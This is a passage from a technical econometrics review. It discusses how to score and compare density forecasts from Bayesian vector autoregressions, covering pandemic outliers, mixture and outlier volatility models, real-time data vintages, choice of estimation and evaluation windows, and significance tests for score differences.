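Hiraki and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that factor models describe the entire predictive density more accurately in the two downturns. Squared errors cannot support this, because they depend only on the centre of the forecast. The evidence on densities, from cumulative log scores and a statistical test, is weaker. When the financial crisis began, most factor models fell behind the benchmark, then overtook it within a few quarters for most of the eight series the paper concentrates on. In the pandemic, static factors forecast prices better at first, and dynamic factors did so from 2021.

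The test produces a model confidence set, a group of models that contains the best one with 90% probability. Based on log scores over the full window, the benchmark is in the set for 19 of the 20 series one quarter ahead and for 18 four quarters ahead. The three-month Treasury spread is the only series for which it is excluded at both horizons. A few extreme quarters can make score differences so variable that the test rarely excludes any model, so these results do not show that the models are equally good.

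For interest rates, spreads and consumption prices, the main shifts in squared error during the pandemic came three quarters later at the four-quarter horizon than at the one-quarter horizon. A surprise in the target quarter would appear at the same date in both plots. The delay suggests that the shifts came from forecasts made just after the shock, which started from extreme data. For example, a forecast made with data up to the second quarter of 2020 is for the third quarter of 2020 at the one-quarter horizon and the second quarter of 2021 at the four-quarter horizon.

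Hiraki and colleagues score each series separately, so their results do not establish how the models rank on joint forecasts. Kastner and Huber found that common factors lowered the separate scores for output and inflation but greatly raised the joint score for eleven series. The factor models here might also score better jointly, or they might score worse if series that normally move together moved apart in 2020.

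### Joint scores with non-normal shocks

Huber and Koop (2023) report joint scores over time in *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks*. They model the shocks as a mixture of normal distributions with different means and covariance matrices, and estimate the number of distributions from the data. Their preferred version adds ordinary stochastic volatility for each series.

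When they fitted a seven-series version with otherwise constant variances to US data from 1960 to early 2022, the model used four components with 95% probability. One covers most quarters. A second, with much higher volatility, covers parts of the early 1970s, the years around 1980 and the financial crisis. The other two appear only in the pandemic.

A forecaster in 2019 could not have estimated those last two components, but the model's prior leaves some room for new ones. With $T$ quarters of data, the prior probability that a quarter needs a new component, given how the others are grouped, is

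$$\frac{\alpha}{T-1+\alpha}$$

where Huber and Koop estimate $\alpha$ and give it a prior mean of 0.5. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $T=240$ the probability is 0.2%, or one quarter in about 120 years. Even this small weight can matter. If the new component fits the extreme outcome well, a weight of 0.2% costs 6.2 points compared with a forecast that had given it full weight, while a normal forecast could lose hundreds.

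Huber and Koop evaluate forecasts from the first quarter of 1977 to the first quarter of 2022, using VARs with four, seven and 28 series. They score each model's joint forecast of GDP growth, unemployment and inflation, and plot its cumulative lead over a 28-series VAR with normal shocks and stochastic volatility. By the end of the period, all three mixture VARs are ahead of this benchmark at both horizons, with the seven-series model furthest ahead. Most of the gains come from the financial crisis and the pandemic. In calm periods, only the four-series mixture VAR beats the benchmark. Huber and Koop infer that small models suffice in normal times and that larger models with non-normal shocks forecast better in unusual ones.

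The plot compares small and medium mixture VARs with a large normal one, so the models differ both in size and in whether they use a mixture. Huber and Koop's separate scores for each series allow a comparison at equal size. The table shows average one-quarter-ahead leads over the same benchmark for models with stochastic volatility.

| Series in VAR | Shocks | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
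|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mixture | 0.182 | 0.339 | 0.117 |
| 4 | Normal | 0.219 | −0.125 | 0.163 |
| 7 | Mixture | 0.039 | 0.979 | 0.181 |
| 7 | Normal | 0.278 | −0.265 | 0.140 |
| 28 | Mixture | −0.188 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
| 28 | Normal (benchmark) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four or seven series, nearly all the benefit of the mixture comes from unemployment. For GDP growth the normal version scores higher at every size. With seven series, the mixture's lead on unemployment is 1.24 points a quarter, or 225 over the 181 quarters. One quarter could account for most of that. US unemployment rose from 3.8% in the first quarter of 2020 to 13.0% in the second. A normal forecast of no change with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points would have missed by 23 standard deviations and lost about 265 points. (Averaging over uncertain volatility fattens the tails and would reduce the loss.)

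Huber and Koop's quantile scores support this reading. A quantile score evaluates the forecast at one point of the distribution, such as the value that unemployment should exceed only 10% of the time, and its penalty grows only in proportion to the miss. The seven-series mixture scored 46% worse than the benchmark at the 10% quantile of unemployment and 15% worse at the 90% quantile. The normal VAR of the same size scored 6% better than the benchmark at the 10% quantile and about the same at the 90% quantile. So the mixture's log score seems to come from a few extreme quarters, while the mixture seems to describe the usual range of unemployment less well.

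One year ahead, mixtures with otherwise constant variances did better than mixtures with stochastic volatility. With four series, the three average leads summed to 0.92 for the former and 0.32 for the latter, and the former also did better with seven and 28 series. Current volatility is less useful for forecasting that far ahead, and the mixture already allows for extreme shocks.

### Modelling the extreme quarters

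Ordinary stochastic volatility is poorly suited to a brief shock because, as Chan points out, it treats changes in volatility as highly persistent. After an extreme quarter, the model forecasts continued high volatility. If this makes the next forecast's standard deviation five times too large, the score falls by an average of 1.13 points for each uncorrelated series.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, add a temporary component to Cholesky volatility:

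$$\Sigma_t=B^{-1}O_tD_tO_t(B^{-1})'$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ still contains the persistent variances. The new diagonal matrix $O_t$ contains a multiplier for the standard deviation of each shock. The multiplier is 1 in ordinary quarters and between 2 and 20 in outlier quarters. The model draws a new multiplier each quarter, so an outlier in one quarter does not widen the next forecast.

In *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, Joshua Chan sets the prior so that an outlier occurs on average once every four years. Suppose a series has a standard deviation of one in ordinary quarters, and an outlier multiplies it by a number equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 20. The resulting forecast scores −0.97 when the outcome is at the centre and −6.8 when it is 10, compared with −0.92 and −50.9 for the standard normal. Allowing for outliers therefore lowers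 the score by less than 0.06 points in a quarter when the outcome is at the centre, and raises it by 44 in the extreme one.

The benefit is smaller in a joint score if many series are hit at once. When outliers arrive independently with probability 1/16, a quarter in which ten shocks are all outliers has probability $16^{-10}$, which lowers the log score by 27.7 points. A single outlier shared by all ten would lower it by 2.8. A version with a common multiplier should therefore suit an event like the pandemic better, for the same reason that common volatility can help when turbulence is widespread.

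Carriero and colleagues report that their density forecasts are much less sensitive to outliers than those of standard Bayesian VARs. Predictive Bayes factors favour the outlier model in the pandemic and in earlier volatile periods. Chan found that an outlier component also improved the Cholesky model on data ending in 2019, so the evidence for including one does not come only from the pandemic.

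Lenza and Primiceri, in *How to Estimate a VAR After March 2020*, use the known date of the shock. Their model multiplies the covariance matrix by a common factor:

$$\Sigma_t=s_t^2\,\Sigma$$

In monthly data, $s_t$ equals one before March 2020, is estimated freely for each of March, April and May, and then decays towards one. This keeps the extreme months from distorting the coefficients, but it cannot improve forecasts made before March 2020 and assigns no probability to another such event later. The outlier model allows for extreme events in both cases, but it is less precise because the extreme quarters must be estimated from the data.

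A simpler treatment removes the pandemic observations from the estimation sample. Lenza and Primiceri find that this may be acceptable for estimating the parameters but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it vastly understates uncertainty. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in a working-paper version of their study, reach a similar conclusion about treating known outliers as missing data. That method does not account for uncertainty about when outliers will occur, and its forecast densities are strikingly tight.

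The treatment of volatility still matters for forecasts made after the pandemic. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares 19 models, including one with Lenza and Primiceri's adjustment, in a post-pandemic forecasting exercise with monetary and fiscal series. Two specifications of the stochastic volatility process gave point forecasts within 1% of each other, but the better one raised the typical predictive density at the outcome by about 6% one quarter ahead and 15% four quarters ahead.

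### Dropping extreme quarters from the score

Removing quarters from the estimation sample changes the forecasts, while removing them from the evaluation window changes only how the economist judges the forecasts. The main argument for removing them from the evaluation window is that a single event should not determine which model the economist chooses.

Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025), in *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, provide an extreme example. Their VAR lets the volatility and skewness (lopsidedness) of the shocks change over time and affect the economy. They compare it with a restricted version, in which volatility and skewness do not affect the economy, and with a version without skewness. They score each series separately, using log scores weighted towards both tails and averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. The table shows the full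 model's total lead for output growth.

| Country and rival model | 1975–2023 | Pandemic quarters | All other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, restricted version | 1,085.0 | 1,108.2 | −23.2 |
| US, no skewness | −4,577.3 | −4,530.3 | −47.0 |
| UK, restricted version | 490.0 | 287.0 | 203.0 |
| UK, no skewness | −4,781.9 | −4,710.2 | −71.7 |

(The pandemic quarters run from the first quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2021. The last column is the difference between the other two.)

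For the United States, the full model is slightly behind both the restricted version and the model without skewness if half a dozen of nearly two hundred quarters are left out. Including those quarters puts it far ahead of the restricted version and far behind the model without skewness, to which it loses by an average of about 900 points a quarter during the pandemic. Scores this extreme depend on the density very far from the centre, where there are no data to estimate any model and simulation is least reliable. An economist could reasonably say that they contain almost no information about which model will forecast better next year.

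The argument for keeping extreme quarters in the average is that they are a large part of the reason for making density forecasts. A central bank that wants only a point forecast doesn't need a distribution. If a model gave almost no probability to something that then happened, it would have badly misled its users. Leaving the quarter out hides this failure and favours models with thin tails.

Choosing quarters by their outcomes also makes the score improper. Let $w(y)$ be zero for outcomes that the economist drops and one for the rest. With $q$ again the true density and $p$ the reported one, the expected score is

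$$\int w(y)\,q(y)\log p(y)\,dy$$

This is highest when $p$ is proportional to $w\,q$, not when $p=q$, by the same inequality that proves the log score proper. A forecaster therefore scores best by reporting the true distribution with the dropped region cut out, which gives crises zero probability.

Dropping even a few extreme quarters can reverse a ranking. Suppose outcomes follow the Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Over all quarters, the correct forecast beats the standard normal by an average of 0.12 points a quarter. If an economist drops the 3% of quarters with outcomes more than three units from the centre, the normal forecast wins by an average of 0.014.

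Multiplying scores by a weight that emphasises the tails creates the opposite bias, because it rewards forecasts that put too much probability there. Amisano and Giacomini proposed such weighted log scores in 2007, and Ferreira and colleagues cite that work as a basis for their own scores.

Selection is harmless if it uses only information available at the forecast origin, because each forecast's weight is then fixed before the outcome is known and cannot affect which report is best. For example, an economist might leave out every forecast made just after unemployment had risen by more than half a percentage point in a quarter. This would remove the forecasts that started from the worst pandemic data but keep the forecast of the second quarter of 2020, when the surprise occurred.

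### Ways to limit their influence

A properly weighted score can limit the influence of extreme outcomes without ignoring them. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed one in 2011, the censored likelihood score. The economist chooses a region $A$ of ordinary outcomes in advance and scores each forecast by

$$S(p,y)=\begin{cases}\log p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in } A\\ \log\big(1-P(A)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

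where $P(A)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the region. Outside $A$, the score depends on how likely the forecaster thought an extreme outcome was, but not on where it fell. This is the ordinary log score for a less detailed description of the outcome, so it remains proper.

If $A$ contains everything within three units of the centre, an outcome of 10 scores −5.9 for the normal forecast and −3.5 for the Student t, so the gap shrinks from 40.8 points to 2.4. When the Student t is the true distribution, it scores 0.06 points a quarter higher on average, so the ranking is correct again. For a joint forecast, the economist can define the region by one or two series, such as GDP growth and unemployment, and estimate its probability from the posterior draws. The drawback is that the score cannot distinguish a forecaster who allowed for a severe recession from one who allowed only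 for a mild one.

The CRPS limits the influence of extreme quarters more strongly, since its penalty grows only in proportion to the distance. At an outcome of 10, the penalty is 9.44 for the standard normal forecast and 9.31 for the Student t, although the probability of an outcome at least that far from the centre is about one in 6,000 under the Student t and less than one in $10^{22}$ under the normal. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the tail-weighted CRPS for US output in the pandemic was 4% worse for the full model than for the restricted version, while the log score put the full model 1,108 points ahead. An economist who cares about the probability of disasters would probably think the CRPS penalizes errors in that probability too little.

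An economist can report the episodes separately without a new score by publishing the average over all quarters, then the totals for the crisis, the pandemic and the remaining quarters. These totals show how much of the ranking depends on each episode. When outcomes define the periods, the subtotals are not proper scores individually, but their sum is. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which uses monthly data, does something similar by repeating its point and density results in an appendix for a window that ends in December 2019. Adding a cumulative plot would also show whether a model's lead in the pandemic came from predicting a wide range of outcomes in advance or from recovering quickly afterwards.

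## Revised data and the choice of evaluation window

An economist who keeps every quarter in the average still has to decide which version of the data to use and when the evaluation window starts. Either decision can change which model scores highest.

### Data as the forecaster saw them

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of most series and revise it as more survey responses and tax records arrive. They also revise decades of data when they change a definition. In 2013, for example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count research and development as investment, which raised its GDP figures back to 1929. Data on interest rates and share prices hardly change after publication.

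In a real-time exercise, the economist gives each model the vintage that existed at the forecast origin. Most published comparisons are pseudo out-of-sample exercises, in which the economist takes one recent vintage and cuts it off at each origin. The cut-off data differ from the data available at the time because the 2005 figures in a 2024 vintage, for example, contain nearly two decades of revisions, and seasonal adjustment usually uses later years as well as earlier ones. The cut-off series also all end in the same quarter, whereas in a real vintage some series are missing their latest values.

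Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, fills these gaps within the model. Suppose the oil price for the latest month is out but inflation is not. Given the parameters, all the series in that month are jointly normal, so the missing values have a normal distribution with mean and covariance matrix

$$\bar\mu=\mu_1+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(y_2-\mu_2),\qquad \bar\Sigma=\Sigma_{11}-\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

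where 1 marks the missing series and 2 the published ones. Conditioning on a future oil price would be cheating, but here the forecaster already knows the price. Pfarrhofer draws new values for the gaps in every MCMC iteration and estimates the coefficients given those values, so the forecast density includes the uncertainty about the missing data.

### Real-time rankings in the United States and the euro area

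Pfarrhofer's data are monthly, and he forecasts one month, one quarter and one year ahead. He uses 99 series for the United States, starting in 1980, with about 240 vintages of FRED-MD, the monthly counterpart of FRED-QD. He uses 94 series for the euro area, starting in 1999, from a database of past issues of the European Central Bank's *Monthly Bulletin*. Both datasets end in January 2019.

He compares twelve VARs. They have three, six or eleven series, their coefficients are constant or drift over time, and they either include or leave out five principal components that summarise the remaining series. All have two lags and a separate volatility process for each series. He scores their joint forecasts of inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate.

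Each month, Pfarrhofer ranks the twelve models by their cumulative joint log scores, once for the real-time exercise and once for the pseudo out-of-sample one, and measures the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of the 66 model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs agree, and −1 for reversed rankings.

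| Horizon | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Close to 1 after 2010, with changes between the two recessions and during the second | Around 0 during and between the two recessions, and negative at times |
| One quarter | Near 0 during and just after the Great Recession, close to 1 later | Positive early on, negative after the debt crisis |
| One year | Close to 1, except mainly between the two recessions | Close to 1, except briefly near the start |

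In the euro area, evaluating models on revised data could lead to a very poor choice for real-time forecasting. Of the twelve models, the three-series VAR with constant coefficients and no principal components ranked first one month ahead on revised data but second to last in real time. The largest model, with drifting coefficients and principal components, led in real time for most of the window.

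Every model scored lower in real time than on revised data, both one month and one quarter ahead. Missing values in the real-time data made the forecasts wider, even for interest rates, because the models forecast interest rates partly from series with gaps. The model Pfarrhofer examines most closely also kept forecasting lower euro area unemployment during the Great Recession in real time than on revised data.

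One year ahead, some models scored higher with real-time data than with revised data. Better data should not lower scores, so the likeliest explanation is that the revised-data forecasts were too narrow and the real-time forecasts scored higher because they were wider. The timing fits this explanation for the United States, where clear differences at this horizon emerged during the Great Recession, but Pfarrhofer does not test it.

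Rankings for single series were less consistent. For US forecasts one month ahead, the density rankings for inflation and the interest rate were nearly the same in both exercises for most of the window, but the rankings by absolute point error were almost unrelated until the Great Recession. For unemployment, τ for the density rankings was only about 0.3 at the end, so roughly 65% of pairs were in the same order. One year ahead, the US point rankings were almost identical for all three series. In the euro area, the one-year density rankings for inflation agreed at first and then reversed after the Great Recession, while those for unemployment agreed throughout.

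Pfarrhofer concludes that pseudo out-of-sample exercises are not enough to establish how models rank. His evidence is strong for the euro area but weaker for the United States, where the joint rankings mostly agreed after 2010. He attributes the difference to the euro area's release schedule, but the first euro area forecasts also used only about five years of data, which could make any ranking unstable. Kendall's τ also does not account for the size of the gaps between models, so a swap in rank counts the same whether the two models were 0.1 points apart or 100.

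### Which release counts as the outcome

Pfarrhofer scores both exercises against the final vintage, so any difference between them comes from the data used to make the forecasts. An economist could instead score the forecasts against the first release, or against the figure published a fixed time later.

The choice between first-release and revised data can reverse a ranking even when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose two normal density forecasts of GDP growth both have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, with means of 0.5% and 1.0%. The agency first reports growth of 0.6% and later revises it to 1.1%. The first forecast's log predictive likelihood is 0.30 higher than the second's on the first release, but 0.70 lower on the revised figure.

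The release also determines how wide a good forecast should be. If the error in forecasting the first release has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the later revision is unpredictable with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error relative to the revised figure has a standard deviation of 0.58. A forecast with the right width for the first release is therefore too narrow for the revised figure. This lowers the log predictive likelihood by an average of only 0.03 points a quarter for one series, but by about 1 point for forty uncorrelated series.

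A bond trader whose profit depends on the market's reaction to the announcement would want a forecast of the first release. A central bank cares more about what the economy did, which the revised figure usually measures better. But in a final vintage, the oldest figures have gone through many revisions and the newest through almost none. The vintage may also use definitions that did not exist when the forecaster was working. Scoring every quarter against the figure published, say, one year later avoids the uneven revision and reduces the problem of changed definitions.

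### Expanding and rolling estimation

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, distinguish three ways of choosing the estimation data. An expanding (or recursive) scheme uses all observations up to the forecast origin. A rolling scheme uses only the most recent $R$ observations. A fixed scheme estimates the model once, on the first $R$ observations.

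The choice between expanding and rolling estimation windows depends on how stable the economy is. Suppose a series has a known variance of one, and the forecaster only has to estimate its mean. With 200 quarters of data, estimation error lowers the expected score by 0.0025 points a quarter under the expanding scheme, and by 0.0125 under a rolling scheme with 40 quarters. If the mean shifted by one standard deviation 20 quarters ago, the loss is 0.41 under the expanding scheme and 0.14 under the rolling scheme.

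Evidence on the best estimation window length varies by series. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) finds that one-month-ahead forecasts of monthly US consumer price inflation became much more accurate when the window grew from 60 to 120 months, and it describes 120 to 240 months as a good compromise. In a financial application, *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) switches from an expanding window that starts at 3,000 observations to rolling windows of 1,500 and 750, and the test results barely change. It discards early observations so that all three schemes forecast the same dates. Otherwise, the shorter windows could start forecasting earlier, and the extra dates could also affect the results.

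Economists can also choose the window length by a formal criterion. *Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, by Inoue, Jin and Rossi, proposes a method for deciding, for example, whether a forecast of inflation in 2014 should use the last 10 or the last 30 years of data. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the theory to regressions on estimated factors. Both methods minimise squared forecast errors, so the window they select may not give the best density forecasts.

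Short rolling windows are hardly practical for large VARs. With forty series and four lags, each equation has 160 lag coefficients, so the prior would almost entirely determine forecasts from a 40-quarter window. Chan uses a recursive exercise, as do Chan and Qi, and both papers rely on stochastic volatility to handle changes in the variances. The coefficients in their models are constant, so old data can still bias the forecast means.

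### How early to start scoring

An early start gives the economist more quarters to score, but the first forecasts rest on less data. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, derive a formula that makes this trade-off precise in a simple case. A larger model adds one useless predictor to a smaller one, and the economist estimates both by least squares with an expanding scheme. Let $\rho$ be the share of the sample before the first forecast. With constant error variance and a large sample, the larger model's total lead in squared error, divided by the error variance, has the same distribution as

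$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right)+\log\rho$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The squares have the same mean, so the expected lead is $\log\rho$, which is negative. For normal forecasts with a known variance, the difference in log scores is half as large.

The table applies this to a sample of 200 quarters. The last column is a separate calculation that assumes the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent across quarters.

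| Quarters before first forecast | Quarters scored | Cost of one useless coefficient, total | Cost per quarter | Standard error of average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.0050 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.0035 | 0.10 |
| 160 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.0028 | 0.16 |

With 200 useless coefficients, the log score would fall by about 1.0 points a quarter for the earliest start and 0.6 for the latest. An early start therefore favours small or strongly shrunk models, while a late one penalises large models less but makes the estimate of every lead less precise.

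Hansen and Timmermann find that an early start also gives the best chance of detecting a predictor that really helps. In a blog post on their work, the econometrician Diebold argues that a test using the whole sample would be more powerful, because the power of an out-of-sample test comes entirely from the data after the split. Hansen and Timmermann (2013) prove in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* that the out-of-sample test is equivalent to the difference between two Wald statistics, which are ordinary in-sample tests of whether coefficients are zero.

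Diebold's criticism is weaker for Bayesian comparisons, where setting aside a training sample makes the result depend less on the prior.

### Matching the target quarters across horizons

In the recursive exercise from 2010 to 2024, the one-quarter-ahead forecasts cover 57 quarters, and the four-quarter-ahead forecasts cover all but the first three. Each of the remaining 54 quarters therefore has more weight in the four-quarter average. If the score for one pandemic quarter is 100 points below normal at both horizons, it lowers the one-quarter average by 1.75 points and the four-quarter average by 1.85. The forecasts then seem 0.10 points worse at the longer horizon, even though they do not get worse.

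The effect is much larger when the missing quarters are unusual. If the first origin is the third quarter of 2008, the first one-quarter forecast is for the collapse at the end of that year. The first four-quarter forecast is for the third quarter of 2009, after the recession had ended, so the longer horizon could look easier.

Forecasts at two horizons can be equal in number but cover different target dates. Berg had 49 forecasts at each horizon for the euro area. If he used the same forecast origins at both horizons, his one-quarter forecasts cover the first quarter of 1999 to the first quarter of 2011, and his four-quarter forecasts cover the last quarter of 1999 to the last quarter of 2011. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* uses the same first target for every window length, but that target is January 1988 for one-month forecasts and June 1988 for six-month forecasts.

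An economist can align the two evaluation windows by starting the four-quarter forecasts three quarters earlier or by dropping the first three one-quarter scores. Misalignment matters less for comparing models at the same horizon, because they all share the same targets, but it does matter for claims that a model's lead shrinks or grows with the horizon.

### Two windows with opposite results

The two US comparisons of volatility specifications give opposite results one quarter ahead. In *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, which evaluates forecasts from 1975 to 2019, Cholesky volatility scores 0.5 to 3.0 points a quarter higher than common volatility, depending on the panel. In Chan and Qi's comparison, which covers 2010 to 2024, common volatility scores 1.01 points higher.

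It is tempting to blame the window, since only the later one includes the pandemic. But the studies differ in several other ways.

| | 1975–2019 comparison | 2010–2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 7, 15 or 30 | 40 |
| First quarter of data | 1959 Q1 | 1969 Q1 |
| VAR coefficients | Unrestricted, with shrinkage | Rank-one tensor |
| Prior on coefficients | More flexible for Cholesky than for common volatility | Normal priors on the tensor's elements for both |
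| Interest rates | Levels | Quarterly changes |
| Standardised data | No | Yes |
| Share of data before first forecast | 26% | 74% |

The prior is at least as likely an explanation as the window. With 15 series, giving both specifications the same kind of prior eliminated Cholesky volatility's lead in marginal likelihood and left it 2 points behind. Chan and Qi's tensor gives both specifications the same coefficient structure, which removes the advantage that came from the prior. This could explain why Cholesky volatility no longer wins, but not why it loses by 1.01 a quarter, because 2 points over about 240 quarters is less than 0.01 a quarter. Something else must account for that gap, such as the window, the choice of series, their order or the tensor restriction.

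The windows share the 40 quarters from 2010 to 2019, which make up 70% of Chan and Qi's window and 22% of the other. If the two specifications scored equally over those years, common volatility's entire lead of about 58 points would come from the 17 quarters since 2020, an average of 3.4 points a quarter. A few pandemic quarters could easily produce a lead of that size. Chan and Qi could check whether the lead comes from the period since 2020 by splitting their quarterly scores at the end of 2019, without re-estimating the models.

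Even for the years they share, the two studies evaluate forecasts against slightly different outcomes. The 1975–2019 study dates from 2022 at the latest and Chan and Qi's data vintage from 2024 at the earliest, so agencies had time to revise the figures in between.

### Choosing the start date after seeing the results

An economist who tries several windows and reports the one with the clearest result will often conclude that one model forecasts better when none does. Rossi and Inoue measured this by simulating samples of 200 observations in which the null hypothesis was true, so that a standard 5% test should reject it in one sample out of twenty. They tried every estimation window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result.

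| Type of test | All windows from 30 to 170 | Five windows |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, neither a special case of the other | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Two models, one a special case of the other | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Whether one model's forecast errors are predictable | 25.3% | 13.6% |

(Share of samples with a false rejection.)

Five independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false rejection 23% of the time. The actual figures are lower because the windows share most of their data, but trying five windows still more than doubles the error rate, and larger samples do not eliminate the problem.

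Hansen and Timmermann studied the same danger for the date that splits the sample into estimation and evaluation periods. When they searched all splits between 10% and 90% of the sample, a test at the 5% level falsely rejected the null 15% of the time with one useless predictor and nearly 22% of the time with five. False rejections were most common for late splits, and searching only between 80% and 90% of the sample produced them more than 10% of the time.

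Chan and Qi's split falls at 74% of their sample, while the earlier study's falls at 26%. Neither study gives a reason for its start date, and nothing suggests that either was chosen for its result. But a reader should ask for more evidence from the later window, because it is shorter and a search there would be more likely to mislead. (Hansen and Timmermann's figures are for squared errors and least squares, so they are only a rough guide to log scores.)

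Their remedy is to compute the p-value at every split, take the smallest, and compare it with the distribution of that minimum when the predictor is useless. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below about 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. They applied this to monthly US inflation, adding four factors from 131 economic series to a simple autoregression. The p-value was close to 1 when the evaluation started in the early 1970s and fell below 10% for starts between 1980 and 1982. The smallest was about 2%, which would be significant at the 5% level by itself but is not after the correction.

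Rossi and Inoue take the largest absolute test statistic across all window sizes and compare it with a higher critical value. When neither model is a special case of the other, the statistic is the average difference in loss divided by its standard error, so an economist can apply it to log scores. For windows from 15% to 85% of the sample, the critical value is 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96. They also offer a test based on the average of the absolute statistics, with a critical value of 1.74.

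Searching many windows can also uncover a difference that a single window misses. In one of their simulations, one model forecast better than the other for the first 160 of 200 observations and equally well afterwards. A test with an estimation window of 20 observations detected the difference in 90% of samples. With a window of 160, the test detected it in only 6%, because the advantage ended before the evaluation began. The corrected test, which searches many windows, detected it in 65%.

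The same happened with real data when Rossi and Inoue compared exchange-rate models with a random walk. With the usual window of 120 months, a model based on central banks' interest-rate rules beat the random walk for two of nine currencies. It beat the random walk for seven with the corrected search, mostly because it forecast better when estimated on short windows.

These corrections are less useful for four-quarter forecasts. In Rossi and Inoue's simulations with 200 observations, the test for two separate models falsely rejected only 0.4% of the time at four steps ahead, far below the intended 5%, and a test that rejects so rarely will miss many real differences.

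Under an expanding scheme, the economist can show without any test how the start date of the evaluation affects a model's average lead. A later start drops the early scores and leaves the remaining forecasts unchanged, so she can compute the lead for every possible start date from one set of results. Changing the window length in a rolling scheme requires new estimates at every forecast origin.

### The fluctuation test

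A search over start dates tells the economist whether a lead survives other choices, but not when one model was better. For that question, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the fluctuation test in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010). It takes the estimation window as given and looks at relative performance over time. If $d_j$ is the difference between two models' log scores for forecast $j$, the economist computes

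$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t}d_j$$

for every run of $m$ consecutive forecasts, where $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the standard deviation of the differences that allows for correlation over time. The null hypothesis is that the models forecast equally well in every period. The test rejects it if the largest absolute value of $F_t$ exceeds a critical value, which is about 3.0 at the 5% level when $m$ is 30% of the forecasts.

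Suppose one model leads by 0.5 points a quarter in the first half of a 57-quarter window and trails by 0.5 in the second half. The two halves nearly cancel, so the average difference over the whole window is close to zero. With $m=17$ and $\hat\sigma=0.6$, the fluctuation statistic reaches 3.4 in the first half and −3.4 in the second, so the test detects the reversal.

The test is poorly suited to detecting a lead that comes from one extreme quarter, because such a quarter raises both the sum in the numerator and $\hat\sigma$. If two models tie in 56 quarters and differ in one, the statistic peaks at about 1.85 whether the difference is 4 points or 400, so the test can never reject. By inflating $\hat\sigma$, an extreme quarter can also hide a steady lead in the other quarters.

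To apply the test to the volatility comparison, both specifications would need the same series, priors and coefficient structure from 1975 to 2024. A gradual change in the economy that favoured common volatility would appear as a slow drift in $F_t$. If the pandemic alone reversed the ranking, the test might not detect the reversal, and the cumulative score plot would be more useful.

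## How certain a ranking is

Suppose model A's log score averages 0.5 points a quarter higher than model B's over 57 quarters, so that A's density at the outcome is 65% higher than B's as a geometric mean. If the quarterly differences have a standard deviation of 3, six times their average, B could easily have come out ahead over another 57 quarters, even though A's lead would look clear in a table of averages.

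### Testing the difference between two scores

Economists usually check a lead in average log score with the Diebold-Mariano test (1995). *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) describes the test for forecast errors, and it works the same way for log scores.

1. For each target quarter, subtract B's log predictive likelihood from A's to get the difference $d_t$.
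2. Average the $N$ differences to get $\bar d$.
3. Estimate the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between nearby quarters:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

4. Compute the t-ratio, $\sqrt{N}\,\bar d/\hat\omega$.
5. Reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if the t-ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

$\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ quarters apart, and $h$ is the horizon. If the quarters in the example are independent, the standard error of the average is $3/\sqrt{57}=0.40$ and the t-ratio is 1.26. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time. With the same mean and standard deviation, the window would need 139 quarters, or almost 35 years, for the t-ratio to reach 1.96.

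Amisano and Giacomini (2005), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, designed a version for density forecasts. The economist chooses a weight $w$ for each possible outcome, for example to emphasise high inflation, and averages the weighted differences:

$$\bar d_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t w(y_t)\,\big[\log p_A(y_t)-\log p_B(y_t)\big]$$

She then divides $\bar d_w$ by its standard error and compares the ratio with the same critical values. If every weight is one, this is the test above. Since unequal weights can make the score improper, the unweighted version is safer. Amisano and Giacomini applied their tests to US inflation forecasts from Phillips curves, which relate inflation to the state of the economy. The best forecasts came from a version that was estimated by maximum likelihood and whose coefficients switch between regimes.

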